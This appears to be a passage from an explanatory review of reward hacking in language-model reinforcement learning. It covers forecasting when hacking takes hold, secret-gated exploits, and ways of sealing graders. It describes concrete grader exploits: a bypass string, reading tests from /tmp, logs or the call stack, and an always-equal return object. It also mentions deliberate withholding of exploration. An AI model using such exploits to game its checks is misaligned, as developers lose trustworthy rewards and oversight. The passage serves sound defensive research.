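S holds the three shares for prompt i. Z holds the logarithms of two initial ratios, correct to other rollouts and hacking to other rollouts, and Δ is how much training has changed these logarithms. The learning rate is η, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A amplifies or shrinks the changes so far, and b adds new ones. SimHack computes A and b from the simulated rewards, using learned weights for how strongly a success on one prompt affects behavior on another.

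For example, suppose a model's responses to a prompt are initially 1% hacks, 20% correct solutions and 79% other responses. If successes on other prompts raise the hacking entry of Δ to 3, the share of hacks rises to about 17%, even if the model has never hacked that prompt.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which took about 133 GPU-hours. They then predicted onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual medians was 0.85. When they instead used five real runs of each recipe to predict five others, the error was 23.5% and the correlation 0.67.

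One of the eight recipes, which had a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero under both methods. This is probably because it never reached 50%, in which case Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9%, which is still good.

The simulator also needs the initial shares. To estimate them, Deng and colleagues sampled each of 992 problems 1,024 times, which took about a million rollouts, as many as about 20 typical training runs produce. Even then, a prompt with no hacks in its samples could have a hack rate of up to 0.3%. SimHack replaces such zeros with a small positive number, so its predictions for very rare hacks could depend on the number chosen. All eight recipes used the same problems and loophole as the runs SimHack learned from, so it can predict when a known hack will become dominant, but not whether the model will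 find an unknown one.

Within those limits, it can help delay onset. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four promising orders for the training problems, then compared them in real runs with four simpler orders: random, easiest first, most often hacked first and most often hacked last. Onset came 96.6% later on average with the chosen orders, and the models solved 4.7% more problems honestly before onset.

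Starting with the easiest problems led to early onset of reward hacking. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct solutions are left to compete with the hacks. Delaying onset is most useful if the developer stops training before hacking begins.

SimHack also ranks problems by how strongly a hack on one spreads to the others. The top-ranked problem was about coloring a grid, and the model returned memorized answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. In that environment, clear hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually dominated training. A developer who inspected only the most common failures could have missed the hard-coding.

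All these forecasts, from plain sampling to simulation, assume that the model doesn't deliberately withhold exploration.

### More rollouts per prompt

More rollouts per prompt led to earlier onset in Deng and colleagues' runs but made take-off less likely in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle world. The results are compatible because Deng and colleagues kept the number of prompts per step fixed, whereas Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the total number of rollouts fixed, so more rollouts per prompt meant fewer groups.

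Suppose a hack succeeds in 5% of rollouts on every prompt. The expected number of groups with at least one successful hack is then:

| Prompts per step | Rollouts per prompt | Total rollouts | Groups with a successful hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 9.0 |
| 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 15.4 |
| 64 | 16 | 1,024 | 35.8 |

Increasing the group size from 16 to 64 rollouts on the same 16 prompts gives training more successful groups per step, so hacking can start at an earlier step. But using the same 1,024 rollouts on 64 prompts, with 16 rollouts each, would produce more than twice as many successful groups. Larger groups can therefore make hacking start after fewer steps but more total rollouts.

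If each rollout has only a 0.1% chance of hacking, both ways of using 1,024 rollouts give about one group that contains a hack, since a group is unlikely to contain two. The choice between them matters most when the hack is fairly common on some prompts.

### Exploits behind a secret

A developer can also try to make an exploit too hard to find. If it requires a random k-bit secret, an agent needs about 2^(k−1) guesses on average, provided nothing about the secret leaks. For a run of N rollouts with m guesses each, the chance that any guess is right is at most

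$$\frac{N\,m}{2^k}.$$

A 20-bit secret, about as hard to guess as a six-digit code, is too weak for a campaign like Beam's. If each of 100 million rollouts contained one random guess, about 95 would be correct. Keeping the chance of any correct guess below one in a million, even with 1,000 guesses per rollout, requires a 57-bit secret. A random 128-bit string is just as easy to generate and leaves a very large margin.

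The secret has to be random, because a language model guesses some strings far more often than others. Seven random letters would provide about 33 bits, but "Tuesday" appeared in about one in 640 of the forest stories in Prime Intellect's experiment, so it provides only about 9 bits against that model. "Whisper", which also has seven letters, provided about a quarter of a bit. One of EleutherAI's deliberately flawed graders skips all tests if the program contains the string BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK. A random string of that length, made of capital letters and underscores, would provide about 119 bits, but this one is easier to guess because it consists of ordinary programming words and the prompts contained hints about it.

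### Held-out tests and sealed graders

Held-out tests are also secrets that an agent can discover. Suppose a grader has 20 hidden yes-or-no questions with random answers. An agent that submits a fixed list of answers instead of a working program has to find the one correct list among about a million. If it gets reward only for a perfect score, that takes about 500,000 attempts on average. If the reward is the fraction of correct answers, the agent can change one answer at a time and keep the changes that raise its score, so it needs at most 21 attempts. Drawing new questions for every rollout would prevent this, because answers learned in one attempt wouldn't help in the next.

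All-or-nothing rewards don't necessarily make models worse at the intended task. In one part of Beam's instruction-following training, a response had to satisfy about 22 criteria on average. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, rewarding only responses that met every criterion produced more fully successful responses than giving partial credit. But in Prime Intellect's experiments, the model adopted the hidden word fastest when it had to pass every check at once, which it almost never did. A developer who removes partial credit therefore has to make sure the model can still succeed honestly often enough to learn.

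A grader loses all of this protection if the submitted program can read the answers. EleutherAI built several graders with leaks of this kind. One wrote the tests and expected outputs to the predictable path /tmp/test_cases.py. Another recorded them in a log before running the submitted program. A third kept the expected results in the same process as the program, which could look them up in Python's call stack. To seal a grader, the developer has to keep the answers out of any files and processes the submitted program can reach, and return only the final score.

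Hiding information from a model, even perfectly, prevents only the exploits that require that information. In the PRIME experiment, the model saw the problem statement but neither the tests nor the flaws in the grader. It still learned to return an object that compares as equal to everything, which passes whatever the expected answer is. Counting the bits in the hidden tests would have greatly overestimated how hard this grader was to exploit.

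Requiring approval from two different graders can make such shortcuts rarer. Reflection found that when only a program checked Beam's responses to formatting instructions, the model learned to avoid the actual task, so Reflection also required a language-model judge to confirm that the response addressed the request. If an exploit fools each grader once in 1,000 rollouts, independently of the other, it fools both once in a million. But if each approval earns separate reward, the model can learn to fool one grader first and then the other, and each first success takes about 1,000 rollouts.

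The benefit is smaller if both graders share a weakness, and a neural judge can have weaknesses that nobody has listed. In a separate part of Beam's training, a judge compared responses for overall quality. In the first version, performance peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited the judge. Reflection collected new human ratings of the latest model's responses every two weeks to catch such problems.
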